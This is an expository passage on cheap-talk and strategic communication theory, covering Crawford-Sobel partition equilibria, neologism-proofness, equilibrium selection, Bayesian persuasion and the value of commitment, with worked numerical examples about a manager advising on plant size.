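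The loss of precision can leave both of them unhappy with the plant's size. If the market supports 1, he would like to build 1 and she would like 1.05, but he builds 0.733. She can't credibly tell him to build more, because she would say the same when the market was merely good. If the market supports 0.5, he also builds 0.733, which is much more than either wants.

### What the general theorem assumes

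Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria take this form far beyond the example. As Sobel later set out the assumptions, the states lie on a line and follow any smooth probability distribution. Each side's payoff has a single peak in the action, and for both sides the best action rises with the state. The principal's ideal action is higher than the agent's in every state, although the distance between them may vary. (If it is always lower, the same results hold in mirror image.)

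Under these assumptions, every equilibrium is equivalent to a partition equilibrium. There is also a largest possible number of intervals, and an equilibrium exists for every whole number from 1 up to it. If a(x, y) is the agent's best action when it knows only that the state lies between x and y, each boundary must satisfy

u_P(a(θ_{i−1}, θ_i), θ_i) = u_P(a(θ_i, θ_{i+1}), θ_i).

This is the same indifference as before, without the midpoints. The original proof contained a mistake, which Wolitzky locates in the step from an equilibrium with N intervals to one with N − 1. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, Kono and Kandori (2021) gave a counterexample to the faulty reasoning and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

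In the example, there is exactly one partition for each number of intervals. The boundaries are θ_n = nθ₁ + 2bn(n − 1), so raising the lowest one raises all the others, and only one choice of θ₁ puts the last boundary at 1. Crawford and Sobel impose this monotonicity as a separate condition, (M), and use it to show that the largest number of intervals rises as interests come closer. Without (M), several different partitions can have the same number of intervals.

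How fast the intervals lengthen also depends on how likely each market strength is. If stronger markets are more likely, the team leader builds above the midpoint of the interval he hears. This pushes the upper plant further beyond what the manager wants at the boundary, so the upper interval needs to lengthen less. In Dilmé's approximation, if a market's probability density rises in proportion to its strength, the squared length of an interval is about 4.8bθ instead of 8bθ, which makes the intervals roughly 23 per cent shorter. If weaker markets are more likely, he builds below the midpoint and the intervals have to grow faster.

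All of this assumes that the principal already knows the state. If she has to spend resources to learn it, the pattern can reverse. Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, shows that a principal biased towards larger actions can then be more precise about larger actions than smaller ones.

The theorem also doesn't cover states with several dimensions, such as the values of the seller's two goods.

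### When interests agree at some state

The limit on precision depends mainly on the assumption that the bias never disappears. In Wolitzky's proof, for any two actions that the principal can bring about, there is a state in which she is indifferent between them, and in that state her ideal and the agent's both lie between the two actions. If the ideals are always at least ε apart, the actions must be too. But if the bias shrinks to zero at some state, the actions near that state can be as close together as you like.

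Whether they get that close depends on the direction of the bias in the highest and lowest states. Gordon (2011), in *Iteratively Stable Cheap Talk*, summarises his earlier results on this and distinguishes two cases. With an *outward* bias, the principal wants a higher action than the agent does in the highest state and a lower one in the lowest state, or at least the same one. With an *inward* bias, she wants a lower action in the highest state and a higher one in the lowest.

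Suppose the manager and the team leader agree that a market supporting 0.5 should get a plant of 0.5, but she overreacts to good and bad news, wanting every departure from 0.5 to be an eighth larger than he does. With this outward bias, she wants 0.95 in a market that supports 0.9 and 0.05 in one that supports 0.1. Suppose also that there are boundaries at 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625 and so on, each half as far from 0.5 as the last, with matching boundaries below 0.5.

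At the 0.75 boundary, her ideal is 0.78125. The plants on either side are 0.6875 and 0.875, and their midpoint is also 0.78125, so she is indifferent between them, as she must be at a boundary. The same calculation works at every other boundary on a smaller scale. There are infinitely many intervals, each half as long as the next one out, so her messages become arbitrarily precise as the market gets closer to 0.5. They are vaguest about very strong and very weak markets, which she is tempted to exaggerate.

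If she instead wants every departure from 0.5 to be an eighth smaller than he does, they still agree at 0.5 and disagree by the same amount as before everywhere else. But now no equilibrium has more than five intervals, with boundaries at about 0.045, 0.318, 0.682 and 0.955. In a good market she is tempted to say that it is closer to average than it is. To discourage this, messages nearer to 0.5 have to be vaguer, so the intervals get longer towards 0.5 instead of shorter. The longest, from 0.318 to 0.682, surrounds the point where they agree.

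By Gordon's theorem, any pattern of bias allows either every whole number of intervals or every whole number up to some maximum. An outward bias always allows every number, and a bias that never changes sign can too. For example, if the manager always wants an eighth more than the market supports, the two sides agree only in state 0, and boundaries at ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on give an equilibrium with infinitely many intervals.

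*Pricing for Information Revelation in Demand Response* (2026), which applies Gordon's results to a model of electricity use, finds that when the bias rises linearly with the state, there can be infinitely many messages if the two sides agree at one of the possible states. Otherwise, the bias has the same sign in every state and the number of messages is finite.

Less disagreement also does not always mean better communication when the bias is inward. Dilmé considers a central bank that knows how much investment suits current conditions. Private investors want to match that level, while the bank wants a level between that one and a long-term goal, so its bias is inward. In his example, intervals grow from the bottom of the range up to the long-term goal and shrink above it.

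Suppose a new governor agrees with investors more closely about high states and disagrees as much as before about low ones. The bank's announcements about low states don't change, but those about high states become vaguer, and both sides are worse off even though their interests are closer. Above the goal, the old governor wanted less investment, which made each interval shorter than the one below it. The new governor wants this less strongly, so the intervals shorten more slowly.

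A new governor who instead agrees more closely about low states makes announcements more precise everywhere, at least for moderate changes, because the intervals grow more slowly as the state rises toward the goal. Dilmé's results are approximations for small conflicts of interest. When conflicts are this small, reducing the bias by the same proportion in every state always improves communication, and so does reducing it in only some states if the bias is outward.

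## What fixes the meaning of a message

With a bias of 0.05, the team leader may end up with one, two or three plant sizes to choose from. Even if he and the manager settle on three, the equilibrium conditions don't determine which word she uses for which size. She could say "small" in the strongest markets and "large" in the weakest, and he would build the same plants as long as he knew the code. Farrell and Rabin point out that Sally could just as well say "swordfish" when her ability is high and "sauerkraut" when it is low.

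Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, consider the choice of words mostly harmless. A white house is *blanche* in French and *biały* in Polish, but speakers of both languages sort houses the same way. How finely speakers sort matters more, because it changes what the listener does.

In games with costly signals, economists often rule out equilibria by asking who would have sent an unexpected signal. Lai and Lim (2018) explain in *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games* why this doesn't work with cheap talk. In any equilibrium with unused messages, the principal could pick one of her usual messages and, whenever she would have sent it, choose at random between it and all the unused ones. All these messages would then mean the same thing, so the agent would respond as before, and there would be no unexpected message to ask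 about.

Many applied papers assume that people play the equilibrium that is best for both sides on average. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008) doubt this in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, because the principal's preference between equilibria depends on the state. If the market supports 0.45, the manager wants a plant of 0.5. She gets exactly that when the team leader ignores her, but in the equilibrium with three intervals he would build 0.3. She already knows the state when she speaks, so she no longer cares about the average over all markets.

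### Unexpected messages in a shared language

Farrell's *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games* (1993) starts from the fact that people already share a language. If Sally says "my ability is high", Rayco understands her even if it never expected to hear those words, and it only has to decide whether to believe them. Farrell called an unexpected message of this kind a *neologism*. Suppose it means "the state is in the set K". It is credible if it meets two conditions:

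- In every state in K, the principal strictly prefers the agent's response to the message, if believed, to what she gets in the equilibrium.
- In every other state, she does at least as well by keeping to the equilibrium.

An equilibrium is *neologism-proof* if no credible neologism exists. The babbling equilibrium between Sally and Rayco fails this test. In it, Rayco always offers the undemanding job. If Rayco believed the claim "my ability is high", Sally's payoff would rise from 0 to 2 when the claim is true and fall from 1 to 0 when it is false, so the message is credible.

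The same test can favour silence. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two jobs needs doing. Rayco can hire her for either job, or for a better-paid post in which she picks the job herself. She gets 3 in the better post, 2 in the right job and 1 in the wrong one, while Rayco gets 3, 5 and −2. In one equilibrium she reveals which job is right and earns 2. If she instead says "I won't tell you", and Rayco thinks the two jobs equally likely to be right, hiring her for either would earn it only 1.5 on average, so it offers her the better post. She prefers this whichever job is right. The revealing equilibrium survives only if Rayco interprets every refusal to answer as naming one of the jobs, which Farrell and Rabin find ludicrous. They therefore also reject the idea that people communicate as much as their incentives allow.

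Lai and Lim tested Farrell's idea in a laboratory with the two games below. The states s and t are equally likely, and each cell gives the principal's payoff and then the agent's.

| Game and state | Action L | Action C | Action R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, state s | 30, 20 | 20, 30 | 0, 8 |
| Game 1, state t | 30, 20 | 8, 0 | 20, 30 |
| Game 2, state s | 50, 20 | 20, 30 | 0, 8 |
| Game 2, state t | 10, 20 | 8, 0 | 20, 30 |

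Full revelation gives the principal 20 in either state of either game. If she says "I won't tell you" and the agent takes this at face value, it chooses L. In Game 1 she then gets 30 in both states, so the neologism is credible. In Game 2 she gains only in state s, so saying it would reveal that the state is s. As the theory predicts, participants reached full revelation more often in the games where it was neologism-proof.

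In the plant problem, however, every equilibrium fails Farrell's test. In the equilibrium with three intervals, the team leader builds 0.733 for any market above 0.467. Suppose the manager unexpectedly says "the market supports at least 0.756". If he believes her, he builds 0.878. In a market of exactly 0.756, her ideal plant is 0.806, midway between 0.733 and 0.878, so she wants him to believe the message in every stronger market and in no weaker one. The message is therefore credible, and the equilibrium fails. The equilibrium with two intervals fails because of a similar message starting at 0.733, and babbling fails because of one starting at 0.6. Chen and colleagues note that every equilibrium fails the test whenever Crawford and Sobel's example has more than one.

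But the new message wouldn't keep its meaning. Once she used it regularly, the team leader would take the old top message to mean a market between 0.467 and 0.756, and would build only 0.611 in response. She would then start claiming "at least 0.756" even when the market was as small as about 0.694. Farrell's test assumes that old messages keep their meaning when a new one appears, so it can reject an equilibrium without leading to another.

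### What the principal wants in the lowest state

Chen and colleagues proposed a weaker condition, *no incentive to separate*. It holds when, in the lowest state, the principal does at least as well in equilibrium as she would if the agent knew the state.

When the market supports nothing, the manager with a bias of 0.05 wants a plant of 0.05. If the team leader knew this about the market, he would build 0, which misses her ideal by 0.05. He builds 0.5 under babbling and 0.2 with two intervals, so in both cases she would rather he knew. With three intervals he builds 0.067, which misses by only 0.017, so this is the only equilibrium that passes.

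This is no accident of the numbers. If the lowest interval has length ℓ, the plant for it is ℓ/2, and she prefers that to a plant of 0 when ℓ/2 ≤ 2b. Since ℓ = 1/N − 2b(N − 1), the condition becomes

b ≥ 1/(2N(N + 1)),

which is exactly when an equilibrium with N + 1 intervals does not exist. An equilibrium therefore passes only if no finer one is possible. Chen and colleagues prove the same for every case that satisfies Crawford and Sobel's condition (M). Without (M), the equilibria with the most intervals still pass, but others may pass too.

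What the principal would like the agent to know matters even if she can't prove it, partly because she is normally tempted to overstate demand. He therefore has little cause to doubt her when she says that demand is as weak as it could be. Chen and colleagues also consider a principal who can prove that the state is no higher than its true value. In the lowest state, she would use such proof to escape any equilibrium that fails the condition. Equilibria that meet the condition would survive, because the agent could treat any such proof as coming from the lowest state.

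Kartik reaches the condition by adding a small penalty for lying. His example is a sales agent who must support a demand forecast with figures and has to spend time adjusting them all if the forecast is false. When the penalty is tiny, the informed party files the highest report in every state and conveys information through cheap talk. Under Kartik's restriction on beliefs, the listener attributes an unexpectedly low report to the lowest state. The informed party can therefore reveal the lowest state by filing a low report, and an equilibrium survives only if the informed party doesn't want to do so. This rules out babbling unless it is the only equilibrium. Chen and colleagues get the same result by assuming a small chance that the principal is always honest and a small chance that the agent believes everything.

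These arguments cover only equilibria in which the principal never sends a lower report in a higher state. Chen and colleagues find that without this requirement, the small chances of honesty and credulity rule out no equilibria in a version with squared losses and finitely many states, messages and actions. The condition also requires a state that nobody would want to imitate. If the bias is inward, the lowest and highest states are both candidates.

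### From the right amount of information to the right words

The no-incentive condition concerns how much the manager reveals, and it would still hold if "small" meant large. Lai and Lim object similarly that Farrell gives neologisms their meaning from ordinary language but still lets the messages in use mean anything. In *Meaningful Talk*, Streb and Torrens build ordinary language into the definition of equilibrium by requiring information to pass through the literal meaning of a message. This excludes informative equilibria that use words in odd senses.

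Gordon and colleagues assume only that the messages have an order that both players know and respect, so that the principal never sends a lower message in a higher state and the agent never responds to a higher message with a lower action. Suppose there are two states, and both players get 2 if the action matches the state and nothing otherwise. Without the order, honesty is risky for the principal because the agent might read every message backwards. The order rules this out, so honesty never does worse than sending the same message in both states, and it does better if the agent's action depends on the message.

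Applying this reasoning repeatedly removes every outcome of the plant problem except the equilibrium with the most intervals. It also implies that a principal with an upward bias, like the manager, uses only the highest messages. If she could name any whole number of millions of euros from 1 to 10, she would say only 8, 9 or 10. The team leader would respond to "build for 8 million" with a plant costing about 670,000, and to "build for 10 million" with one costing 7.33 million. So even players who agree on which messages are higher need not take instructions literally.

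In 1993, Karl Wärneryd and, separately, Andreas Blume, Yong-Gwan Kim and Joel Sobel took an evolutionary approach. In a population whose messages carry no information, listeners' responses to an unused word can drift, because how they would respond to it doesn't affect their payoffs. If enough listeners happen to respond with the right action for some state, speakers gain by using the word in that state. When interests coincide, listeners gain too, so the word catches on. Once the code is fully informative, no new word can improve on it. When interests differ, the principal may want a new word to catch on in one state but not in another. According to Chen and colleagues, this is why evolutionary arguments are of little help in choosing between the equilibria of Crawford and Sobel's model.

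Lai and Lim also ran their two games with meaningless symbols instead of English. In most groups, the two available symbols acquired distinct meanings. After 20 rounds, the experimenters added a third symbol. An agent who doesn't know what the new symbol means should choose L. In Game 1, L appeals to the principal in both states, so the symbol comes to mean "it could be either". In Game 2, L appeals to her only in state s, so the symbol soon comes to mean s. As this reasoning predicts, the third symbol disrupted the existing code in a smaller share of groups in Game 2 than in Game 1.

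### Announcing one's own plans

So far only the agent has acted. Now suppose a large plant is worthwhile only if the manager hires sales staff. She can then announce what she will do, and the agent has to consider whether she will still want to do it.

Farrell and Rabin distinguish two properties that an announcement of intent can have. An announcement is *self-committing* if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true, and only then. When two friends want to eat together, "I'm off to Eatery 2" has both properties. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by shirking no matter what the other does, "I will work hard" has neither.

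Robert Aumann devised a game in which one holds without the other. Artemis and Calliope each decide whether to hunt stag or rabbits. Artemis's payoff is listed first.

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Artemis says that she will hunt stag. This announcement is self-committing, because if Calliope believes her and hunts stag, Artemis gets 9 by keeping her word and 8 by breaking it. But if Artemis plans to hunt rabbits, she still wants Calliope to hunt stag, because Artemis then gets 8 instead of 7. She would make the announcement either way, so Aumann concluded that Calliope learns nothing from it. Calliope should hunt stag only if she is at least 7/8 sure that Artemis will.

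*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness 2000) quotes Farrell's 1988 reply that Aumann's argument is compelling if Artemis chooses her move before she speaks. It is less clear that the argument holds if she speaks first, because she may expect Calliope to believe her, in which case hunting stag is her best move.

Charness tested both orders on students in Barcelona, using similar payoffs. Without messages, both players chose the equivalent of stag in 16 per cent of pairs. This rose to 86 per cent when one player sent a message and then chose a move. When the sender had to record the move first, it was 38 per cent, and the difference from no communication was not statistically significant on the most cautious test. Some groups in that treatment settled on stag and others on rabbits.

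The order of message and move shouldn't matter to a perfectly calculating sender, who could plan both together. Charness suggests that recording the move first makes the sender's self-interest easier to see. In a prisoner's dilemma, 79 per cent of messages promised cooperation but only 10 per cent of moves were cooperative, so the students didn't simply feel bound by what they had written. Aumann was right that the sender would announce stag whatever she planned, but in this experiment making the announcement usually changed her plan.

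### When small changes in preferences destroy an equilibrium

The manager's partition equilibria don't depend on exact knowledge of her preferences, since she strictly prefers her own message in every state except at the boundaries. But the adviser earns 2 if the agent hires firm B and 1 if he hires firm A, whatever the facts, so her messages are informative only because she is indifferent between them.

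Barton (2022, revised 2024) proves in *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* that talk can't influence the agent in such cases if the principal's preferences also vary slightly in ways that only she knows. This holds however small the variation is, provided it is spread smoothly over the possible preferences. The principal is then in the same position as the seller who alone knows her own margins.

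Communication can survive if the adviser's preferences also depend slightly on which firm is right. In the equilibrium described earlier, she always says "B" when B is right and randomizes between "A" and "B" only when A is right. In another equilibrium of the same game, she names the right firm three times in four, whichever it is. This requires her to be indifferent between the two messages in both cases. If she cares even a little about the agent, her payoffs change differently in the two cases, and the agent can adjust its responses to restore her indifference in one case but not both. The second equilibrium therefore disappears. The first survives because it requires her to be indifferent only when A is right.

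Barton generalises this by drawing a line from each state to each message that the principal sometimes sends in it. For almost all payoffs, an equilibrium can survive some range of small changes only if the lines connect everything without forming a loop. With two states, either concern for the agent or a dislike of lying stabilises every equilibrium without a loop. With more states, either can fail. Concern for the agent fails in one of Barton's examples, where a salesperson can persuade a customer only by exposing him to a costly mistake. A salesperson who cares about him won't do so, and they are left with babbling, which is worse for both. A dislike of lying stabilises an equilibrium only if the principal lies in just one state, or if only one of her messages is ever a lie.

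### Preparing for the worst equilibrium

An agent that can't tell which equilibrium will occur might instead try to limit its losses in the worst case. In *Adversarial Elicitation*, Iakovlev (2026) asks how much the agent can guarantee itself in the worst equilibrium where the principal uses at least two messages. (Iakovlev reverses these labels, calling the party that decides the principal.) The agent can announce a rule for responding to messages and choose the probability that the rule will bind it. If the rule doesn't bind, the agent is free to do whatever looks best after hearing the message.

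In his example, the state is low or high, actions run from 0 to 1, and the principal always wants a higher action. The agent's rule is to choose 0 after "low" and 1 after "high", and it binds half the time. The principal will use both messages only if they give her the same payoff on average. "High" gives her 1 more when the rule binds, so "low" must give her 1 more when it doesn't. That is possible only if "low" convinces the agent that the state is certainly high, and "high" convinces the agent that it is certainly low. So whenever she uses both messages, she fully reveals the state by saying the opposite of what it is.

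The drawback is that the agent does exactly the wrong thing whenever the rule binds. The agent can reduce this loss by using a milder rule that binds more often. If the rule binds nine times in ten, the two prescribed actions need to differ by only 1/9. But if the rule always binds, the principal can send messages at random whenever they give her the same payoff. If it never binds, babbling is again an equilibrium. At either extreme, the agent can guarantee itself only the payoff it would get without communication.

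Iakovlev proves that a rule that sometimes binds can guarantee the agent more, and that under his assumptions two messages are enough. Such a rule doesn't always help. If the agent's loss is the squared distance from the state and the principal's payoff is simply the action, his formula implies that the agent gains nothing even from the best rule in its best equilibrium. No rule can prevent the principal from sending the same message in every state, a case he sets aside. He has in mind, for example, an algorithm that follows a fixed rule in most bail or loan decisions while human officials decide the rest. The officials may decide few cases, but because they draw their own conclusions from what people report, they can make those reports informative enough for the algorithm to use.

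## Who gains compared with no communication

Even without a partly binding rule like Iakovlev's, talk can't make the agent worse off on average. As in games of pure conflict, it could always ignore the messages and choose a₀, its best action under the prior. If P(m) is the probability that the principal sends message m, then

Σ P(m) max_a E[u_A(a, θ) | m] ≥ max_a Σ P(m) E[u_A(a, θ) | m] = max_a E[u_A(a, θ)].

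With communication, the agent can choose a separate action for each message, whereas under babbling it takes the same action, a₀, whatever the message. Its expected payoff is therefore at least as high as under babbling, and strictly higher if a₀ stops being a best response after at least one message.

The principal has no such guarantee, because only the agent can restore a₀. If she ignored her data and sent messages at random, the agent would still respond as if they were informative.

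### Gains in the plant example

In the example of the manager with a bias of 0.05, if the team leader knows only that the state lies in an interval of length L, his expected squared error is L²/12. The state falls in that interval with probability L, so his overall expected loss is the sum of L³/12 over all the intervals. Her loss can be calculated from his.

| Equilibrium | Agent's expected loss | Principal's expected loss |
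|---|---|---|
| Babbling | 0.0833 | 0.0858 |
| Two intervals | 0.0233 | 0.0258 |
| Three intervals | 0.0159 | 0.0184 |

With three intervals, his typical error (the square root of his loss) falls from about 2.9 million euros to about 1.3 million.

Her loss is 0.0025 higher than his in every row, which is b². After each message he builds the average of the states it could mean, so his errors cancel out and E[a − θ] = 0. Therefore

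E[(a − θ − b)²] = E[(a − θ)²] − 2b E[a − θ] + b² = E[(a − θ)²] + b².

Since b² is the same in every equilibrium, they both rank the equilibria identically before she sees the data. Crawford and Sobel show that, under their condition (M), both sides at that stage prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals.

Once she has seen the data, she may disagree. If the market supports 0.45, for example, silence would have given her exactly the plant she wants. She would have preferred silence in every market between 0.35 and 0.567, or about 22 per cent of the time. He would have done better to ignore her in markets between 0.4 and 0.617, also about 22 per cent of the time, but he can't tell when he is in one of them.

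### When talk hurts the principal

The two sides can also disagree before anyone knows the state. Suppose the team leader is again choosing between firms A and B, which are equally likely to be right for his project. This time the manager would prefer him to hire neither, because her own staff would then do the work.

| | Right firm | Wrong firm | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's payoff | 1 | 0 | 3 |
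| Team leader's payoff | 1 | −2 | 0 |

Without communication, hiring either firm would earn him −0.5 on average, so he hires nobody, and he gets 0 while she gets 3. With communication, there is also an equilibrium in which she names the right firm, he hires it, and each of them gets 1. She can't gain by naming the other firm, because he would hire it and she would get 0. Compared with no communication, he gains 1 and she loses 2.

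She might say "I won't tell you". If he takes this at face value, he still thinks the firms equally likely to be right and hires nobody, which gives her a payoff of 3 in either state. The refusal is therefore a credible neologism, and the truthful equilibrium fails Farrell's test. The babbling equilibrium passes because she never wants him to know which firm is right.

As with Sally's refusal to say which job needs doing, the truthful equilibrium survives only if the team leader treats the principal's refusal as evidence for one of the firms. That belief is hard to defend when she has the same reason to refuse in both states. So this example shows that talk can hurt the principal in equilibrium, but it is weaker evidence that she would accept that harm.

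Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No. Transfers*, studied firms, regulators and political bodies in which the decision-maker can't pay for information. They proved in a standard model that, when the two sides disagree enough, communication benefits the decision-maker and hurts the informed party, whether or not the decision-maker can commit to a decision rule. Earlier research had suggested that both sides would welcome communication. Melumad and Shibano suggest that the harm to the informed party might explain why some laws limit what decision-makers can ask, and why some parties avoid talking before a decision.

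*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyses the same kind of preferences, and its algebra shows where the harm comes from. The agent wants to match the state, while the principal's ideal action rises by only α when the state rises by 1. With squared losses, her expected payoff is a constant plus (2α − 1) times the average of the agent's squared action. More information makes the agent's action vary more, which raises that average. She therefore gains from informing him if α is above ½ and loses if it is below. The manager with a fixed bias gains because her ideal action rises one for one with the state, so α is 1.

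Now suppose she wants a plant of 0.5 in an average market and wants its size to vary only a quarter as much as the market does. In a market that supports 0.9, for example, she wants 0.6. One equilibrium has two messages, "below average" and "above average", and he builds 0.25 or 0.75. She reports honestly because in a below-average market her ideal, though close to 0.5, is still nearer to 0.25 than to 0.75. His loss falls from 0.0833 to 0.0208, while hers rises from 0.0052 to 0.0365. She would have preferred him to build 0.5 in every market except the two most extreme, where she is indifferent. Either message makes him move further from 0.5 than she wants, and she can choose only the direction.

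### Where the agent's guarantee fails

The agent's guarantee holds only if it interprets messages correctly. In the earlier contractor problem, a team leader who naively followed a manager whose interests matched his only 70 per cent of the time would lose 0.5 on average, when he could have hired nobody and lost nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude, conversely, that if persuasion systematically harms its audience, the audience's rationality may be limited. The guarantee also fails if the agent has promised to obey every instruction or if the principal can overrule it, because the agent is then no longer free to ignore her.

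Communication can also hurt the person it informs because of how other people react to it. Suppose the team leader's project earns 9 million euros if demand is strong and 1 million if it is weak, with equal odds, and his satisfaction is the square root of his earnings in millions. Without insurance, his average satisfaction is 2. An insurer that knows no more than he does could guarantee him 5 million at a fair price, raising his satisfaction to about 2.24. But if the insurer learns that the manager will tell him about demand before he decides whether to buy cover, it will expect him to buy only when demand is weak, and it will withdraw the offer. Unless he has some other use for the information, the manager's honesty makes him worse off. Ignoring her wouldn't help, because the insurer couldn't see him doing it.

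One informed party may say less because it expects another to say more. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that a listener can be worse off with more informed parties or better outside information when disclosing verifiable information itself lowers an informed party's payoff. This doesn't happen in their models where concealing or falsifying information itself lowers that payoff.

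The agent's own research can also backfire. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) describes a trade-off for an agent that learns something before the principal speaks. The knowledge is useful in itself, but it may leave the agent with a belief at which even the best equilibrium is poor. The agent still does at least as well as it could by ignoring the principal from then on, but it may do worse than if it had known less before she spoke.

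### A principal who can promise how she will talk

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model of *Bayesian persuasion*, the principal commits in advance to a disclosure rule, which fixes the probability of each message in each state. The agent knows the rule and therefore what each message means, so babbling occurs only if the principal chooses it. The obedience condition is the only remaining restriction on her choice of rule.

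Such commitment is sometimes realistic. US prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and medical researchers must register a trial's design before enrolling patients if they want a major journal to publish the results.

*Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (Arieli, Gradwohl and Smorodinsky, 2023) gives an example that allows a direct comparison with cheap talk. An expert, the principal, knows whether policy A or policy B is right. A policymaker, the agent, thinks each is equally likely to be right and adopts a policy only if he is at least 60 per cent sure of it. Whichever policy is right, the expert gets 4 if the policymaker adopts B, 3 if he adopts A and 1 if he adopts neither. To match the 60 per cent threshold, suppose the policymaker gains 2 from adopting the right policy, loses 3 from adopting the wrong one and gets 0 from adopting neither.

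| | Expert's average payoff | Policymaker's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 1 | 0 |
| Cheap talk, best equilibrium | 3 | 0.33 |
| Binding promise to tell the truth | 3.5 | 2 |
| Expert's best binding rule | 3.83 | 0.33 |

In the second and fourth rows, the expert follows the same rule. She always says "B" when B is right. When A is right, she says "B" two thirds of the time and "A" the rest of the time. When the policymaker hears "B", he is exactly 60 per cent sure that B is right, so he is willing either to adopt B or to do nothing.

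If she has to keep to the rule, he can adopt B every time she says "B". If she doesn't have to, and he still always adopted B, she would say "B" even when the rule called for "A", because B earns her 4 and A only 3. In the cheap-talk equilibrium, he therefore adopts B only two out of three times she says "B". This lowers her average payoff from saying "B" to 3, so she has no reason to overuse it.

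The policymaker doesn't gain from the expert's best binding rule, because he is indifferent about adopting B whenever she recommends it. The same happens in Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example. A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The chance of guilt is 30 per cent. Cheap talk produces no convictions, and a fully revealing investigation produces them in 30 per cent of cases. The prosecutor's best investigation always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty and does so with probability 3/7 when the defendant is innocent, which produces convictions in 60 per cent of cases. The judge is then right 70 per cent of the time, the same as if she always acquitted.

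Commitment can also help both sides. If the manager with a bias of 0.05 could promise to report demand exactly, her loss would fall from 0.0184 to 0.0025 and the team leader's from 0.0159 to zero. She would want to make that promise, because her loss always equals his plus the square of her bias, b². The manager who wanted plants to vary only a quarter as much as the market did would promise to say nothing.

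A principal who can commit never does worse than in her best cheap-talk equilibrium, because she can commit to communicating as she would in that equilibrium. Kamenica and Lin (2024) prove in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* that, with finitely many states and actions and for almost all payoffs, commitment gives her no advantage exactly when one of the best rules she could commit to involves no randomization.

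To see why, suppose her best rule sends one definite message in each state, but in some state she would prefer the agent's response to a different message. She could then send that other message in that state with a tiny probability. For almost all payoffs, the agent strictly prefers its response to each message, so a small enough change wouldn't alter what it does. She would gain, so the rule couldn't have been her best. Her best rule therefore never gives her a reason to break it, which makes it a cheap-talk equilibrium too.

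If the agent has n actions and the payoffs are random, commitment has no value in at least 1/nⁿ of cases, and the share approaches that minimum as the number of states grows. The minimum is a quarter of cases with two actions and one in 27 with three.

The agent's private information can help the principal under cheap talk but not under commitment. Suppose the policymaker also gets a weak private clue, which points to the right policy 60 per cent of the time. Arieli and colleagues' construction then gives the expert about 3.17 from cheap talk instead of 3. When A is right, both messages must still give her a payoff of 3. When B is right, his clue more often supports B, so sending "B" earns her about 3.33. Under commitment, such a clue can hurt but not help her, because she could already have built one into her rule. In many other cheap-talk models, the agent's private information makes the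 principal's messages less informative.

### Outcomes that talk cannot reach

An outcome is *efficient* if no other way of matching actions to states, including those the two sides would have no incentive to follow, would make one side better off without hurting the other. Cheap-talk outcomes are often inefficient. In *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information*, Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2026) prove that in games with finitely many states and actions, for almost all payoffs, a cheap-talk outcome can be efficient only if each state leads to one action with certainty.

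When B is right and the expert says so, the policymaker randomizes and still does nothing one time in three, although both would prefer him to adopt B. If he always adopted B in that state and otherwise behaved as before, the expert's average payoff would rise from 3 to 3.5 and his from 0.33 to 0.67. He can't do this because the expert also says "B" in some cases when A is right.

A stronger result holds when the principal's payoff doesn't depend on the state. If she values every action differently and each action is best for the agent under some belief, a cheap-talk outcome is efficient only when the agent always takes her favourite action. So whenever talk influences the agent in such a game, both sides could in principle do better. Talk may still be better than no communication, as it is for the expert and the policymaker.

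Outcomes can be inefficient even without randomization. In the plant example, each state leads to a single plant size, but in the strongest market he builds a plant of size 0.733 when both sides want at least 1. Commitment does not always ensure efficiency either. The same paper finds that persuasion is inefficient over a wide range of prior beliefs when the agent chooses between one safe action and several risky ones.

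### When it helps for the principal to know less

An expert seller can lose a sale because she knows too much. *Optimal Information Design in Sender-Receiver Cheap Talk Interactions* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2024) gives an example in which the seller, who is the principal, has an artwork that is equally likely to be an original, a good fake or a poor fake. The buyer wants only an original. The seller is happy to sell an original or a good fake, but not a poor fake, because that could hurt her reputation. Each cell shows the seller's payoff and then the buyer's, and both get 0 if there is no sale.

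| | Original | Good fake | Poor fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs from a sale | 1, 1 | 1, −5 | −5, −5 |

If the seller can tell originals, good fakes and bad fakes apart, she will call a good fake an original. The buyer would then lose 2 on average by believing her, so he never buys. If she knows whether the work is a fake but can't judge how good a fake it is, she would lose 2 on average by selling a fake, so she no longer wants to sell one. She can then truthfully say whether the work is an original, the buyer believes her, and both average ⅓.

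The paper proves that when the agent has only two actions, limiting the principal's information doesn't lower the agent's payoff if it raises hers in her best equilibrium. She can gain only if the agent starts to follow her recommendations, and it does so only if that is at least as good for it as ignoring her. With more actions, a limit that helps the principal can hurt the agent. The manager who wanted her own staff to do the work would prefer not to know which firm was right, but the team leader would then lose the advice that earned him 1.

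Giving the manager less information can also help in the plant problem. Suppose the manager with a bias of 0.05 sees only which tenth of the range demand falls in, and the team leader knows this. If she reports truthfully, he builds the midpoint of that tenth. The plant she wants on average is 0.05 larger, halfway between this midpoint and the next, so she has no reason to exaggerate. All ten messages are now credible, compared with at most three when she saw demand exactly. The team leader's loss falls from 0.0159 to about 0.0008, and the manager's from 0.0184 to about 0.0033. The arrangement fails if she can secretly look at the full data, because she would then exaggerate whenever demand was near the top of its tenth.

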